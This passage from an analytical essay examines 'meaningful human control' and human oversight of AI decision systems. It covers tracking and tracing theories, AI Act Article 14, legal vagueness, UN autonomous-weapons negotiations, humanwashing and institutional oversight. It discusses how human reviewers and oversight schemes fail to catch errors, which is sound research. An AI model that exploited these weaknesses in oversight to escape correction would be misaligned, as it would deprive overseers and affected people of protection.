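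The second office's decisions would still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, and if the software counts as high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override it. A definition of control by reasons is therefore a poor test for an exemption, because claimants could lose their safeguards even though no person had considered their case. It works better as a duty the office must meet in addition to giving people the powers in Article 14.

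The definition also suggests different repairs than an error count would. The first office could add evidence about house moves to the file, or train one team leader to understand the software and make them clearly responsible for its results. But tracking depends on what the staff know as well as on the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high, which a crew can rely on only if they know about the error. Similarly, an experienced caseworker may have learned to discount high scores for people who moved recently. If a temporary worker replaces her, the office can lose control even though the software hasn't changed.

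### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system must track. In one of their examples, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They count the weapon as meeting both conditions, since it responds to her reasons and she is clearly to blame. A minister who wanted to save money could similarly order software that stops payments to people who are unlikely to appeal. The minister would control the software, but that control would not protect the claimants.

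Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. That is reasonable in a theory of control, but a legal duty to reduce risk needs more. A statute using this definition would have to specify which reasons count, and could start with health, safety and fundamental rights, which are listed in Article 14(2) of the AI Act.

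In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds another ambiguity in the word "reason". It can mean a consideration that moves someone to act (a motive) or one that really counts in favour of acting (a good reason). If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motive but no good reason. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern good reasons, because theories of responsibility do. People with an irresistible addiction act on a motive, their desire for the drug, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

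Veluwenkamp's argument is persuasive, but it seems to conflict with the case of the commander, whose weapon does not respond to the best reasons. The theory allows the commander to count as part of the system, and counting her removes the conflict. She could have recognised the reasons against the attack and held the weapon back, and someone who can respond to good reasons but chooses not to is still in control.

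Veluwenkamp also raises a problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible. Many consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results, imply that everybody has the same reason to prevent a given harm. A system that responds to this reason responds to everyone's reasons equally, so tracking cannot single out one person as responsible. Baum and colleagues, who use distant reasons to explain how people might oversee AI agents in advance, reply that the relevant reasons depend on a person's role. A professor who supervises students has reasons to make time for them that a stranger lacks. They concede that this limits the theory to systems with somebody in a suitable role. This limit matters little in a benefits office, because the law can create the role and require the office to fill it.

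### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Even complete agreement on the relevant reasons may not determine what a system should do. Kozlovski uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. Kozlovski argues that such cases are common and that existing accounts of tracking do not deal with them.

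They also cause problems for tracing. Suppose software recommends giving a donated organ to one patient when the case for another is just as reasonable. The doctor may be able to explain why the choice was acceptable by saying that the first patient is younger, but that does not explain why the software recommended this patient over the other, so the doctor cannot fully answer for the recommendation.

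Kozlovski finds that three proposals for making tracking workable leave the problem unsolved:

- Veluwenkamp's restriction to good reasons does not help when the good reasons themselves fail to settle the choice. It might also lead a car to refuse to drive a gambling addict to a casino, which many people would find overbearing.
- Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, propose a "moral operational design domain", which sets moral limits on what a system does and considers. The car could then ignore the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination, but hard choices would remain within the limits.
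- The scale of near and distant reasons, on Kozlovski's reading, gives each reason a value, which requires a common unit that may not exist.

The last criticism goes a little too far, because a scale of closeness need not measure importance. Lucy's car can put safety before her wish to drive without calculating how much each is worth. But the scale can't settle a conflict between two equally distant reasons, such as recovering public money and keeping a family in its home.

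Human officials face the same hard choices, so the objection does not show that people would do better without the software. A system can also avoid every option that the reasons rule out, even if several remain. Kozlovski mentions two ways to choose among those. People can adopt a more precise version of the standard, or they can commit to one option and so make it their own. Software could also decline to make a recommendation, but Kozlovski notes that doing so often would limit its usefulness.

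In the benefits office, the question of whether a claimant committed fraud usually has an answer. Deciding whether to keep paying during an investigation is harder, and the office should make that choice openly in a published rule instead of leaving it to a software setting.

### Three words with several meanings each

The philosopher Scott Robbins doubts that people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" have noticed how much it leaves open. He examines each word separately, according to CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023), a notice from a research centre at the University of Bonn. "Meaningful" may describe the human, who must be suitably qualified, or the control, which must be more than nominal. It may also refer to the things that matter in life and that people want to control themselves. The human could be the designer, the operator, the government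 or the person the decision affects. They might control the training data, the inputs or the outputs. The first benefits office, for instance, has a say over every output but not over the training data.

"Human" could describe a style of control that a machine might have. Tracking alone would permit this, since software could respond to moral reasons with no person involved. Tracing rules that out by requiring someone who understands the system and can answer for it.

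Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does less for the people a decision affects. Both of its conditions can be met even if claimants never learn why the software flagged them and have no way to correct a wrong address. A law based on this definition would need to separately give claimants the right to an explanation and the right to correct errors in their data.

### Whether an inspector could verify it

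Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons, but they do not supply a test. An inspector could build one from the conditional statements. They could take 200 files from claimants known to be honest, make copies that differ only in the date of the last house move, and have the software and caseworkers process both sets. If the office would stop 5 payments in the first set and 70 in the second, house moves are affecting decisions when they should not. The inspector could then add something that ought to matter, such as proof of declared income, and see whether the payments continue.

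To test a more distant reason, the office could announce that it will no longer stop a family's payments before a hearing if the family has a baby. The inspector would then measure how long decisions take to change. None of this requires access to the software's internals.

Like planted errors, such tests cover only what their designers thought to include, and people may disagree about which facts should matter. They are also much easier to run on a few facts in a benefits file than on everything a car might meet on the road. An inspector could therefore show that a system fails to track a particular reason, but rarely that it tracks all the relevant ones.

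Tracing looks easier to check, because the inspector can ask who is responsible, but it is also easier to fake. An office could write a name into a job description and ask that person to sign it. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and points out that declaring the safety driver responsible would not be enough to satisfy the condition. The person also needs suitable training and a system that allows them to act. An inspector could ask the named person to predict how the software will treat 20 unfamiliar files and to explain where it tends to go wrong, since someone who had only signed the form would probably do badly.

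The most developed attempt to turn the theory into practical guidance is by Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and arrived at nine principles. Two are tracking and tracing. The others tell organisations to:

- distinguish people close to the system's operation from those who influence it at a distance;
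- consider the whole system, including its institutions;
- apply the theory both when designing a system and when evaluating it;
- keep improving the system and its users' skills;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- settle how people and the machine share control;
- build in backups.

Calvert combines these in a diagram of the people and organisations around a system, with questions to help users adapt it. For the benefits office, the diagram would show how the caseworker, the supplier, whoever trains the staff, the regulator and the public can each change what the software does. Drawing it could well reveal that the engineer and the manager each expect the caseworker to catch errors.

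The diagram is much more useful for tracing than for tracking. Calvert admits that tracking is "more difficult to capture" and leaves its technical side out of scope, so each organisation must define and validate the relevant reasons. Calvert and others have proposed a way to score how much control each person involved with an automated vehicle can exert, but this method also concerns tracing. Research on measuring meaningful control more generally is still under way. Calvert illustrates the framework with medical diagnosis but does not report a trial on a working system. The paper also overstates its fit with the AI Act by describing the Act as requiring a human in the loop for high-risk systems. Article 14 generally allows a human on the loop as well.

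An inspector could check whether an office had completed Calvert's diagram and whether the people named in it had the necessary training and authority. But the office that flags recent movers and the office that waits for a second tax record could submit nearly identical diagrams, so the inspector would still need the altered files to tell the two offices apart.

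## The case for leaving the terms open

Lawmakers could also decline to choose among these definitions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee every high-risk system, whether it marks suspected tumours on medical scans or flags benefit claims as fraudulent. Radiologists and caseworkers do such different work that a definition precise enough to guide an inspector in a benefits office could cause harm in a hospital. Legal theorists have several arguments for leaving a word like "effectively" open, and diplomats have used open wording about human control of weapons for more than ten years.

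### Cases that lawmakers did not foresee

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Whoever wrote it had probably never weighed the peace of the park against children's pleasure in such toys. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture". Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they cannot have decided what they want in each one. If they fix a word's meaning in advance, they gain predictability but decide some future cases without having considered them.

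If the AI Act required everyone to spend at least five minutes on each flag, it would ignore how much the time needed varies. A radiologist may see within seconds that the software has marked a surgical clip, but need half an hour and an older scan to judge a faint shadow. The Act instead requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, so an inspector can consider what each task requires.

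A word with open texture still excludes some cases. No sensible reading of "effectively" covers a caseworker who approves flags without opening the files. Hart's argument also shows only that some uncertainty will remain however carefully lawmakers write, not that they should leave more than they have to.

### Guidance without a number

Timothy Endicott goes further in *The Value of Vagueness* (2011), arguing that a precise law can be more arbitrary than a vague one. Suppose the AI Act required overseers to catch at least half of a system's errors. That would be a great improvement in the benefits office, where the caseworker at first caught 6 of 30, but far too lax in a hospital, where a missed error could mean an untreated cancer. A figure strict enough for the hospital might be impossible for any benefits office to meet.

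Jeremy Waldron argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) that vague laws can guide people, contrary to a common complaint. His example is a law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, which makes them think about the traffic, the weather and the road. Similarly, a hospital that has to make oversight effective must find out which errors its radiologists miss and why. If the law only required it to allow three minutes for each scan, it could comply without investigating those errors.

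For several years in the 1990s, Montana had Waldron's kind of law, which required daytime drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent". In 1998 its Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles an hour, because the statute gave drivers no fair notice of which speeds were illegal. The state brought back a numerical limit the next year. A hospital facing a fine for ineffective oversight could similarly argue that the law gave it no fair notice of what counted as effective.

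Montana's drivers at least knew that the law was meant to prevent crashes, whereas a benefits office may not know whether oversight is meant to catch errors or to give claimants a hearing. Endicott and Waldron defend vagueness about how much of something the law requires, but their arguments give much less support to ambiguity about what the law requires. Article 14(2) removes some of that ambiguity by naming the risks oversight should reduce, though it does not rank them.

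### When precision is worth its price

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost. He says a rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or an authority applies it. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, and people have to pay for advice or guess what a court will decide.

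A simple version of the trade-off is that a rule is worth writing if

number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule.

Suppose it would cost €2 million to study benefits software well enough to set a fair minimum hit rate, and a clear rule would then save €10,000 in legal and expert fees each time someone had to apply it. The savings would cover the cost of the study after 200 cases. Writing the rule makes sense if thousands of offices use similar software, but not if 30 hospitals use an unusual kind of scanner.

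Kaplow also warns against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard. A rule can have many exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Lawmakers could therefore handle the variety of AI systems without open wording, by writing one rule for scanners and another for benefits tools. The better reason for open wording is that nobody yet knows enough about most of these systems to write good rules for them. This reason weakens as evidence accumulates, and it may not hold for long for common systems.

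### Agreement without a shared theory

Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) makes the political argument that people who disagree about deep principles can often agree on what to do. A lawyer who cares about dignity and an engineer who cares about error rates may both want radiologists to be able to reject a marking, and both may object when a caseworker stops a payment without opening the file. They can agree on these cases without first deciding whether oversight is a causal role, a reduction in harm or a response to human reasons, a question that might keep them from ever finishing the law.

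Sunstein distinguishes this from agreement on an abstract principle whose applications people dispute. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. The five abilities listed in Article 14(4) are fairly close to an agreement on particulars, whereas the word "effectively" reflects agreement on a principle. Legislators can pass a law containing such a principle without agreeing on how it applies to any hard case.

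### Two phrases for weapons

"Meaningful human control" has had the longest trial of any of these terms. It comes from a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, lists the report's three elements:

- information: the operator and those who plan an attack know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects;
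- action: a human operator does something positive to start the attack;
- accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the results.

The original proposal was fairly definite. Trabucco objects that the law of armed conflict already requires the information, that accountability after an attack does not affect how the weapon behaves, and that requiring a positive human action for every attack would give up the main advantage of autonomy.

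The US defence department had already chosen another phrase. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the other delegations in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A commander may exercise appropriate judgement in releasing a weapon that later finds its own targets, but nobody then takes the positive action that Article 36 wanted for each attack.

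*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) explains why many governments nevertheless took an interest in the campaigners' phrase. Non-specialists could understand it, and its "constructive ambiguity" helped bridge governments' positions. It also let governments stop arguing about which weapons are autonomous. The British defence ministry had reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does. The Pentagon applied it to any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, which arguably includes landmines. By asking how much control people should have over any weapon, governments could discuss the weapons they already owned.

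The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "exactly where the international consensus stops", because even supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about what made control meaningful.

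### Reversing three words

The states asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), so they left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it, such as a responsible chain of command, limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

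Human Rights Watch, one of the campaigners, at first accepted either wording, writing in its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". In March the US delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a ban. Many delegations thought the US proposal too weak.

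When the experts met for the last time, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair suggested "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgment and control". The automatic transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates argued at length about the new order. Israel welcomed it because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it might include a machine controlling itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) now asked that "human" apply to both nouns.

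The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September with the reversed phrase. According to the UN transcript, Turkey said on the last day that it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the phrase created no new legal standard. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference failed in November to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

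### What remains when nobody may say "control"

Chalmers's method of elimination helps to show what the delegations were disagreeing about. If they had to stop using "control", "judgement" and "meaningful", they could still ask the following questions:

| Question | Positions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Must a person direct the weapon continuously? | Norway, Pakistan and Turkey all say no. |
| Must people be able to act on a new assessment if circumstances change during an attack? | Norway says yes, where the law requires a reassessment. Israel says that measures taken before use may be enough. |
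| Must states apply every safeguard on the list? | The Red Cross says yes. Canada and Israel say no. |
| May a weapon select people as targets? | The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want a ban, which the draft lacked. |
| Should there be a binding treaty? | Jurist cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that support one or are open to it. The United States and Russia oppose negotiating one now. |

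The dispute about continuous control was largely about wording. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", because nobody can intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has seconds to respond. Norway replied that it took the words to mean only that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires them to make one.

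This clarification resolves only part of the disagreement. Pakistan objected to wording that might let a state comply by deciding in good faith, before launch, that an attack would be lawful, even if nobody could then limit what the weapon did. Its delegate contrasted care, a standard of conduct, with capacity, an ability to act. A diligent commander can take care and still lack the capacity to limit the weapon. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people cannot call off the attack, so even a duty to keep this capacity would need a time limit.

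Whether autonomous weapons may target people does not depend on the phrase "human judgement and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, and the proposed ban does not mention control. The paper also proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A government could accept every version of the phrase and still reject both proposals.

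The dispute over word order, by contrast, looks like a negotiation over usage. Greece, Norway and Denmark were willing to accept either order if the rest of the text made the human role clear. The order still mattered, because military lawyers will cite whichever phrase stays in the text, and Israel and Pakistan each wanted to rule out a reading they thought dangerous.

Delegates can also agree on words but mean different things by them. The Red Cross and Israel both maintained that human control adds no new rule to the law of war. The Red Cross meant that existing law already requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack. Israel meant that human judgement and control are possible ways to comply with the law, but that the law does not require a human determination for each use. They could sign the same statement about existing law and still disagree about whether a particular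 attack was legal.

### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose replacing the single phrase with rules that vary by weapon and use. They compare Israel's Harpy, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy, with air-defence systems such as Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. All of these can select and attack targets without a human. But civilians may enter the Harpy's area long after anyone last checked it. The defensive systems shoot at incoming objects, and nobody has challenged their autonomy in international talks.

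Any rule would have to preserve three roles for people: preventing a failure from turning into an unlawful attack, being accountable for what happens, and making the moral decisions. Because nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require a high level of human control over selecting and attacking targets. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses if they all accepted that less control would still preserve the three roles.

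This plan deals with Hart's worry about unforeseen cases, because a new weapon comes under the strict default until states have examined it. It also changes who gains from delay. A government that wants more autonomy in weapons can interpret an open phrase generously while the talks continue, but under the default it would have to persuade the others. The plan's main weakness is that the governments that would need exceptions have to accept the default first. Agreeing on a list of weapons might also take years, since states spent a week on the order of three words.

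The approach may be easier to apply in civilian law, where a regulator can grant exceptions without unanimity. The regulator could require a competent person to approve every decision to stop a benefit payment, then allow lighter oversight for software whose errors an office has measured and whose decisions it can quickly reverse. The AI Act already has one specific rule of this type, the two-person check for remote biometric identification. For a medical device that has to react within seconds, the regulator would need a different default.

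### Contracts that borrow an open term

Private contracts can depend on the same words. According to Varella, in early 2026 the US defence department pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms of use, which banned using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, its competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Varella quotes the agreement's reported wording, which bars using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...".

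If the clause is reported accurately, it sets no standard of its own and depends on other rules, some of which the department writes and can change. Directive 3000.09 also refers to human judgement, and a few days later the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control". A lawyer for the department could therefore argue that its policy never explicitly requires "human control", though a court might well treat the two phrases as equivalent.

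Anthropic's reported restriction is also imprecise. If an officer launches a Harpy-like weapon and cannot recall it, it is unclear whether the decision to launch counts as human oversight. The companies' terms differ mainly in where the limit comes from. Anthropic set its own ban, which the department could not remove by changing department policy.

### Who fills the gap

Hart, Kaplow and the others assume that someone with authority will eventually supply what the lawmakers left out. In the EU, courts can do this, as the Court of Justice did when it decided that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A court decides on real facts, and its ruling makes the standard more precise for everyone. But the uncertainty harms people until a court rules. If the caseworker lets 24 wrongful stops through each day, 220 days a year, a ruling that takes three years will come too late for 15,840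 people.

Standards bodies can act before any harm occurs. However, a technical committee that sets a minimum hit rate also decides how many wrongful stops are tolerable, which is a political choice. Lawmakers who leave that choice to engineers make it harder for voters to see who is responsible.

The weapons talks have no comparable body, so each government largely interprets the phrase for itself. Russia supports human control but wants states to choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law. International tribunals sometimes fill such gaps, and Ukraine credited the standard of the "reasonable military commander" to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. But a tribunal usually rules years after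 an attack, and only if it has jurisdiction.

Delegates could not agree on whether the listed safeguards were compulsory, and Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence because it made them neither mandatory nor optional. This wording may have been needed for consensus, but it does not help a commander decide whether to apply the safeguards. Ukraine's delegate said leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but states should choose it "with our eyes open", because others may exploit the gap.

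The safeguards suggest a better way to leave a term open. The Red Cross pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration for an attack, but it still wanted states to be obliged to limit both. Article 14 could likewise require each organisation to state what its oversight is for, measure how well it works and justify the level of performance it accepts, without setting one figure for every system. A hospital and a benefits office could then choose very different hit rates, and an inspector could ask each to explain its choice.

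## The case for dropping loop language and relying on institutions

Some critics would drop terms like "human in the loop" rather than define them better or leave their definitions open. They would instead make organisations justify their AI systems before using them. These critics object to the metaphor and, more deeply, to how much the law expects of individual reviewers. Someone can accept either objection without the other. For example, if the benefits office removed "human in the loop" from its brochures, the caseworker would still have 90 seconds for each flag.

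### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that mentions a human in order to present an AI system as favorably as possible, without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They model the word on "greenwashing", which means similarly flattering claims about a product's effect on the environment.

The argument for dropping loop language builds on the point that decision software normally lacks the feedback of a real control loop, so "in the loop" can only have its everyday meaning of being kept informed. We expect a person in a control loop to act, but we don't expect that of a colleague copied into an email. A claimant who hears that the benefits system has a human in the loop may therefore think someone is in control, when the office has only promised that someone is informed.

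The phrase also leaves out differences that affect the decision. The caseworker might see the software's score before or after she reads the file, and she might have information about the claimant that the software lacks. Some researchers prefer "computers in the loop", to put people back at the centre, but Wilson and colleagues reject this too because it still implies a loop. They advise readers to ask whether the human is training the system or deciding cases, what effect the human has, and what evidence shows it. If a human takes part in decisions with no evident effect, they consider the label probable humanwashing.

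This is a good argument against the phrase in advertising, although Wilson and colleagues did not count misleading advertisements or test what readers take the phrase to mean. Technical writers can define it exactly, as Baum and Laux do, but they could also do without it. A regulator can make the same distinction in plain words by writing "must approve each decision" or "can veto a decision". But dropping the metaphor would not improve Article 14 of the AI Act, which never mentions a loop and is hard to apply because of the word "effectively".

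### What 41 policies ask of a reviewer

The deeper complaint comes from Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. By human oversight, Green means a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend it for public bodies. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance, and 10 concerned risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. They take three approaches:

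| Approach | Documents | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A human takes part, or the person affected gets safeguards. |
| Emphasising human discretion | 14 | A human can depart from the algorithm's advice. |
| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | A human can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. |

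None of the last seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely. Green pieced together its three components from what they have in common.

Green concludes that the policies have two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem safe, so agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. Green argues that if an agency trusts its software only because staff will often override it, the agency should improve the software or stop using it. The benefits office, for example, could stop its software from treating a house move as a sign of fraud instead of paying someone to notice each time it does.

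That argument goes too far if it rules out every imperfect tool. Doctors use cheap screening tests that produce many false alarms, then follow up positive results with a more accurate test. Software that is right about 270 of 300 flags could likewise be a reasonable first step towards a proper investigation, but a flag and a 90-second look are not good grounds for stopping someone's payment.

Better training might help reviewers, but Green gives three reasons to doubt that it would be enough:

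- Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.
- Agencies want algorithms for consistency and people for flexibility, without saying which should prevail. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, let judges consider risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence.
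- Even a perfect reviewer cannot fix a system with an unjust purpose. Correcting every false match would not answer someone who objects to mass surveillance by face recognition.

The first of these reasons is weaker if the reviewer has information the software lacks. A caseworker who can phone the claimant may catch errors even though she would predict fraud less accurately than the software across all 300 files.

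### Blame for the nearest person

A reviewer who cannot prevent errors may still take the blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an accident, which protects the technology.

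Green describes such a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief called the investigation "sloppy", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but their superiors had chosen to give them that system.

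Operators may also have a reason not to use their formal authority. Many American states require doctors to consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The company that makes the score insists that doctors may disagree with it, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*. The caseworker would be in a similar position if her manager reprimanded her for every fraud she missed but never for stopping an honest person's payment.

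Elish's argument is a reason to stop using operators as scapegoats, but removing the operator would not by itself shift the blame to the people who chose the system. The office manager could blame the supplier, the supplier could blame the office's data, and the claimant might find that nobody takes responsibility for the mistake.

### Nine jobs for the human

Crootof and colleagues, who are American law professors, complain that lawmakers add human reviewers without saying what they are for. They do not argue for or against having such reviewers. Lawmakers tend to reason from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and assume that a combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the initials. For example, people may be better than a self-driving car at dealing with strange debris on the road, but they cannot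 take over in an instant. In 16 known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

They identify nine jobs that a law might give the human:

- correcting errors and bias, or adapting a decision to unusual circumstances;
- keeping the system safe when it fails, by taking over or shutting it down;
- giving reasons for decisions;
- protecting the dignity of the people affected;
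- bearing responsibility;
- standing in as a sign that somebody has done something about the risks of automation;
- slowing the process down;
- keeping a human employed (the "warm body" role);
- helping people to use the system.

These jobs require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand the decision but need not be able to change it, and someone who takes the blame needs no power at all. A law that requires only a human in the loop therefore lets an organisation choose the job that costs it least.

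Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's job and then regulate the people and the machine as one system, as American regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the whole system. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring deployers to give overseers training, authority and support (Article 26(2)), but it still divides responsibility between provider and deployer.

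Other measures can sometimes serve the purposes of human oversight better than a human in the loop. Audits and performance targets can reduce errors, a duty to disclose reasons can help justify decisions, and a right to contest a decision can protect dignity. Making companies pay for the harm they cause can hold them accountable.

Researchers may have made a mistake similar to the lawmakers'. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that they treat oversight as one generic strategy and try to generalise from highly stylised experiments. Goldenfein distinguishes between laws that require a human as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, or as an input to a supply chain. The human's relationship to the organisation and share of responsibility differ in each case. Green's first conclusion should therefore be treated with caution, because a result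 about one kind of reviewer may not hold for another.

### Making the agency justify its software

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". In the first of its two stages, the agency must explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, whether the agency should use the algorithm depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm. Trust requires rigorous tests on the task in question and access to the code and training data, with stricter tests where errors would do more harm.

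| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is less trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **The algorithm is more trustworthy** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions. | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit. |

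If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also test the combination. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick and harm nobody, and then testing the staff who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the system, including whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another. Throughout, the default assumption is that oversight does not work, and the agency must prove otherwise.

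In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report in public before voting on it. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to public comments.

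Under this scheme, the benefits office would have learned before launch that its caseworker caught only 6 of 30 wrong flags, and the council could have refused permission. The manager who signed the report would also find it harder to blame the caseworker later. But Green designed the scheme for public bodies. City councils don't vote on a bank's lending software, so a regulator would have to review the systems of private companies.

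### Distrust and working relationships

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) keeps human overseers but does not assume that they will do their job well, since they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Democratic theorists have argued that people can trust a government more safely when its institutions are built on distrust, as when courts can check what officials do. Laux applies this idea to overseers and proposes six principles for designing their role, one of which requires justification. In the benefits office, the caseworker might have to record a reason for each stopped payment, and a colleague from another team might check a random sample.

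Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, locates the problem in the relationships around the overseer. Banks treats expertise as something that develops through people's dealings with others, rather than as a fixed skill. Good oversight therefore depends on how the professionals who use AI relate to one another, to the system's developers, and to the people their decisions affect. For example, a caseworker may learn from a colleague that high scores for recent movers are unreliable, but she may never ask if the score looks certain. Developers who have watched her work may understand why the file needs to show when an address last changed.

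Banks draws on research into expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law, but does not test whether offices with better relationships catch more errors. The essay is also in tension with Laux's proposal, because a caseworker who works closely with the developers will understand the software better but may become reluctant to criticise it. An office could address this by encouraging that contact while keeping the person who audits the caseworkers independent.

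### Whether new words would fare better

Regulators added "meaningful" to stop organisations from getting round "solely" with a nominal human, but left the new word undefined. "Institutional oversight" could have the same problem. An agency could publish a long report that nobody reads, and a council that approved 40 such reports in an afternoon would be rubber-stamping too. Laux's distrust should therefore extend to the reviewing institution.

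A factual description is harder to abuse than any label, including "human in the loop", because an inspector can test it. The benefits office could state that a caseworker must approve each flag, that she has 90 seconds for each one, and that she rejected 6 of 30 wrong flags in the last test. The office might still choose a flattering test, but an inspector could repeat it to check the reported result. A law could let companies keep the phrase if they published these facts beside it, which would probably achieve more than banning it.

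### The standard that a review needs

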